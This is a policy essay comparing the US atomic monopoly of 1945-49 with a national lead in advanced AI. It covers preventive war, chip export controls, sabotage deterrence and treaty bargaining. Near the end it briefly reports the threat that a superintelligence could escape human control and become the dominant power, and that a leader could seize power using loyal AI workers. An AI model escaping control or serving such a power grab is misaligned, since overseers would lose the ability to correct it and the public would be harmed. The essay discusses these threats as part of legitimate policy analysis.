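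Quester argues on moral grounds that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood, and the Office of Net Assessment study also puts aversion to starting wars first. Americans had no comparable aversion to atomic bombing itself. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 percent approved of the attacks on Japan, which had attacked Pearl Harbor. The study suggests that Truman could have launched a preventive war only by making the Soviet Union look like the aggressor. The Berlin blockade gave him a possible pretext in 1948, but he chose an airlift. This fits the moral explanation, though he had only about 50 bombs at the time.

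Confidence in containment probably mattered too. If the Soviet Union was cautious and would eventually weaken, as Kennan thought, the United States could live with a Soviet bomb. VPM's *The Failure of Rollback and Preventive War* (2006), an extract from a book, argues that the Soviet collapse completely vindicated this view. Truman could not have known that in 1950, but to reject preventive war he only had to think that waiting was less dangerous than a war that would begin with the loss of Europe.

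The evidence therefore best supports different explanations for the periods before and after September 1949. Before then, Truman hardly had to consider preventive war, because analysts expected a Soviet bomb to be years away and the American stockpile was small. Afterward he did have to consider it, and both his aversion to atomic war and the danger to Europe were reasons to reject it. Because both reasons were always present, nobody can say whether he would have refused if Europe had been safe.

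A later case separates these reasons somewhat better. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants before its first test, when the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. Burr describes an April 1964 study in which Robert Johnson of the State Department found serious risks in a surprise attack, including a wider war with the Soviet Union and a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The United States did not strike, but Kennedy and his advisers had been willing to consider an unprovoked attack on a few plants, so the American aversion to starting wars was not absolute. It was probably much stronger toward the kind of war Truman's planners had in mind, which would have begun with the atomic bombing of dozens of cities.

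## What the case can tell us about a single holder of advanced AI

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats the recommendation as a sign that many Americans believe they are racing China. AGI might help to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The first country to have superintelligence might gain a lead like the one the United States had in 1945.

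The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the American atomic monopoly to a lead in advanced AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and asks whether its holder would use it to set up a single world authority. He suggests the United States might have tried this after 1945, either by building up its arsenal and threatening any rival's atomic industry, or by trading the bomb for a strong international government.

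The stockpile records make the threat look much less feasible than Bostrom implies, since the United States had enough bombs for even the minimum attack only in the last months of the monopoly. The atomic monopoly also never met the definition used in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which requires that a state be able to get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely.

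### How far AI resembles atomic energy

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan partly for its lessons about AI. They chose atomic energy because people took its power seriously from the start, many feared it could destroy civilization, and states competed over a complex, fast-moving science. They also list important differences. The table adds what each would mean for a state trying to keep a monopoly.

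| | Atomic energy in the 1940s | AI | Effect on a monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mainly private companies | Harder to keep, because a government must also control its own companies |
| Openness | Basic physics public, engineering secret | Research more public and international | Harder to keep |
| Economic value | Unclear | Already large, in many industries | Harder to keep, because restrictions cost more |
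| Verification | Tests and large weapons visible from abroad | Few outward signs | Harder to enforce |
| Visible danger | Hiroshima | Risks that depend more on theory | Harder to win support for strong measures |
| Military value | Levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack | No obvious limit | More worth keeping |

Openness in AI has changed since Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, while most laboratories in China, which is behind the United States in AI, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

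Some critics reject the comparison altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and summarizes the objections, which are that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that software is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. But the review included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history, so it is weak evidence that the analogy helps more than it misleads.

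The objections are strongest against copying an institution such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. They matter less when working out what a monopoly would require, because each requirement from the 1940s can be compared with AI separately.

### How long the American lead might last

The atomic monopoly lasted 49 months. Recent estimates of the American lead over China in AI are all under a year. The German broadcaster DW reports that China's lag has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months.

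In April 2026 the American government's AI testing center judged the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to be about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). In July another Chinese company, Moonshot, introduced Kimi K3, which ranked above a model that had been the American company Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios thought the lead might have collapsed. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent. A month later *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

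These figures do not all measure the same thing. A gap of 3 percent on a test could represent many months of work if both countries' models are close to the maximum score. Comparisons of public models also leave out any work that companies have not released. Still, American officials can measure the present gap much better than their predecessors could, because they can run Chinese models themselves. Analysts in 1947 had to infer Soviet progress from shipments of calcium. Predicting the gap a year ahead seems no easier now than it was then.

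An eight-month atomic monopoly would have ended in March 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had just been written and the United States had fewer than ten bombs.

A short lead could matter more if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Suppose that the leader is eight months ahead and that capability, on some suitable scale, doubles at a steady rate:

Doubling every 12 months: 2^(8/12) = about 1.6 times as capable

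Doubling every 2 months: 2^(8/2) = 16 times as capable

The same eight months would then be a modest advantage in one case and a huge one in the other. But the leader would also have to keep its methods secret. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues, based on Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, that the key ideas would leak even if security were as tight as it was at Los Alamos. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the AI policy institute IAPS, predicts that American security will be too weak to stop China from following technical work inside American projects.

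### Whether chips are easier to control than uranium

The closest counterpart to uranium is the advanced computer chip. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage explains that a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands dominate the supply. Groves thought he had cornered the world's uranium, but the Soviet Union then found more in Saxony. A country seeking its own supply of advanced chips, by contrast, has to build factories that are extremely expensive and hard to hide.

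Chips are harder to control once they leave the factory. They are not radioactive, and a company can use chips that are in another country. Brundage cites a report that Chinese companies flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American restrictions. A company can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

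So far the restrictions have not kept China far behind. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), written for the same commission that proposed the new Manhattan Project, finds that open models have helped Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier despite a serious shortage of computing power. This resembles the Soviet Union's success in building a bomb despite having poor uranium ore.

Chip controls may hold a country back for longer than uranium controls did. Once the Soviet Union had filled its first reactors, a shortage of uranium could no longer keep it from a bomb. But a country needs chips to train each new AI model and more chips to run many copies of it, so a shortage could keep holding it back. Better algorithms weaken chip controls, because they let a laboratory do more with the chips it has.

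### Finding and sabotaging a rival's project

Large data centers are much easier to find than the Soviet plutonium reactor was, because they need a lot of construction and electricity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that rival projects are probably easy to see and sabotage as long as advanced training takes many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

It is harder to know what a data center is being used for than a reactor. Brundage doubts that anyone could tell from outward signs alone whether its chips are doing civilian or military work. Destroying a data center might also achieve less than destroying a reactor, since the owner could keep a copy of the finished model elsewhere.

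Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) that relies on such sabotage. They argue that a state close to dominating others through AI would invite attacks on its data centers and other infrastructure, and that fear of these attacks could deter any state from seeking dominance. They call this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

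The atomic monopoly is a poor precedent for a rival attacking a leading AI project, because the Soviet Union could not have attacked the plants at Hanford or Oak Ridge. But it does show how hard it is to time such an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. A president who had used the CIA's forecasts of the Soviet bomb to choose the last safe moment to attack would have acted years too late.

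### What a lead could force a rival to do

The United States could not use its monopoly to make the Soviet Union do very much, even though the Soviets had no atomic bombs. China has nuclear weapons, and the political scientist James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that AGI is unlikely to change what such weapons do for their owner. To disarm China, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missiles and hidden bombs at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, without a realistic test. If missile defenses became very good, China could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities instead.

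Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They cite fears that AI could locate submarines or make a nearly perfect missile defense possible, and add that guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them. Fearon replies that new weapons need factories, trained operators and thousands of practical decisions, however brilliant the design. Evidence from the 1940s supports him here, since the United States needed more than three years after its first test to prepare the attack its planners wanted.

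*Strategic Preemption* offers a simple way to see how much depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates the prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the fixed cost of acting, the prize must be worth at least:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

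If D is 100 and I is small enough to ignore, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success requires a prize of about 11, and one with a 50 percent chance requires a prize of 100. The paper argues that nothing similar restrains the leader in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely. But China would still have its nuclear weapons when an American company built AGI. The formula would keep applying until AI could reliably disarm China, and Fearon doubts that it could.

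### Whether a government would act

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one. The United States did not fight to preserve its atomic monopoly, which fits their estimate that the overall risk is low.

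Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, but they warn that a government might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly. The moral objection to attacking could be weaker than it was for Truman, since a cyberattack could disable a data center without killing anyone. But there could also be less motive to attack, because nobody has seen an AI equivalent of Hiroshima.

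The United States and China keep racing to develop more powerful AI models even as they express concern about them, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The next month President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote both men, do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence.

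### How long enforcement would have to last

A victorious United States would have had to stop a new Russian bomb program perhaps every three years. Keeping others from advanced AI could become harder each year. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects any system of deterrence to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Suppose that a forbidden model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and that progress cuts the number to a third each year:

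10,000 ÷ 3⁵ = about 41 chips after five years

Inspectors who could easily find 10,000 chips might never find 41. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has fallen by a much smaller factor since 1945, because physics sets a minimum.

However, the enforcer would have more choices short of war than Baruch did. Brundage describes penalties escalating from an end to chip exports to tariffs, embargoes and finally military threats. Chips could also contain a switch that lets the supplier turn them off remotely. These measures would work best while the violator depended on foreign chips, but China may make more of its own over time.

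A holder of superintelligence might enforce a monopoly much more easily by using AI to watch everyone else. But it would first have to control the AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become the dominant power, a danger that did not exist in the atomic case.

People could also abuse such a system. Truman's control of the bomb depended on scientists, air crews and a civilian commission, any of whom could have refused an improper order. Fearon cites research on the possibility that a leader could seize power by using AI workers loyal to one person.

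### The case for using a lead

The best argument for using a lead is for using it peacefully, to gain time for safety. According to Hatz, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous in one model of technology races. Each may fear that if it stops to make its AI safer, the other will overtake it. A country that was comfortably ahead could slow down without losing its lead, so restricting a rival's chips might give it time to work on safety.

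The leader has only as long as its lead lasts, and it has to use that time well. The United States had four years and didn't hurry for much of that time. Trying to extend a lead can also frighten the other side. Stalin began a crash program in response to Hiroshima. Patell and Guest warn that rivals might take extreme preventive action if they feared that American AI would threaten their survival, even if they were wrong about what it could do.

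### The case for bargaining it away

A lead helps in negotiations only while it lasts. Advanced AI may also be easier to give up than the bomb was. By giving up the bomb in 1946, the United States would have lost a weapon it relied on to defend Europe. If superintelligence is likely to escape control, a country loses much less by not building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes, mainly because of this risk, that countries halt development until they can proceed safely. The argument will persuade only governments that believe in the danger.

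A bargain may also be easier to reach under the present balance between the United States and China than it was under the atomic monopoly. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because the plan seemed to preserve American dominance. The superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each could destroy the other. If this is right, the United States would find it easier to reach an agreement with China now than after gaining a much larger lead.

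Several proposals look back to 1946. Hatz describes one by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revives the idea of international control. It would allow a limited spread of advanced AI in return for rules on its use and a share of the benefits. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants a treaty to prevent superintelligence without creating a global dictatorship. His group hopes to reach Trump through people such as Vice President JD Vance, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Guerreschi's funding appeal, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, raised no money on the site where he posted it. In it, he promises a more inclusive way of making the treaty than the one used in 1946.

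Clearer and better-informed policymaking would address only part of what went wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that it would have saved international control, given how much inspection each side needed and feared.

The leader would also have to make a believable promise not to exploit its position. Patell and Guest explain that this is difficult because the gains from breaking the promise could far exceed any damage to the leader's reputation, and a later government might have different aims. But they think partial reassurance could be enough, because a rival would not be sure that the leader could dominate it or wanted to. The promise might need to last only until the rival caught up.

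In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare for any outcome by becoming more resilient and better able to counter an enemy's AI, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

Technology might be able to improve inspection more than any other part of a bargain. The inspections proposed in 1946 would have revealed much more about a country than its uranium. Brundage hopes special hardware could confirm how a country uses its chips without revealing its other secrets. He also notes that past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation, which is longer than any current estimate of the American lead.
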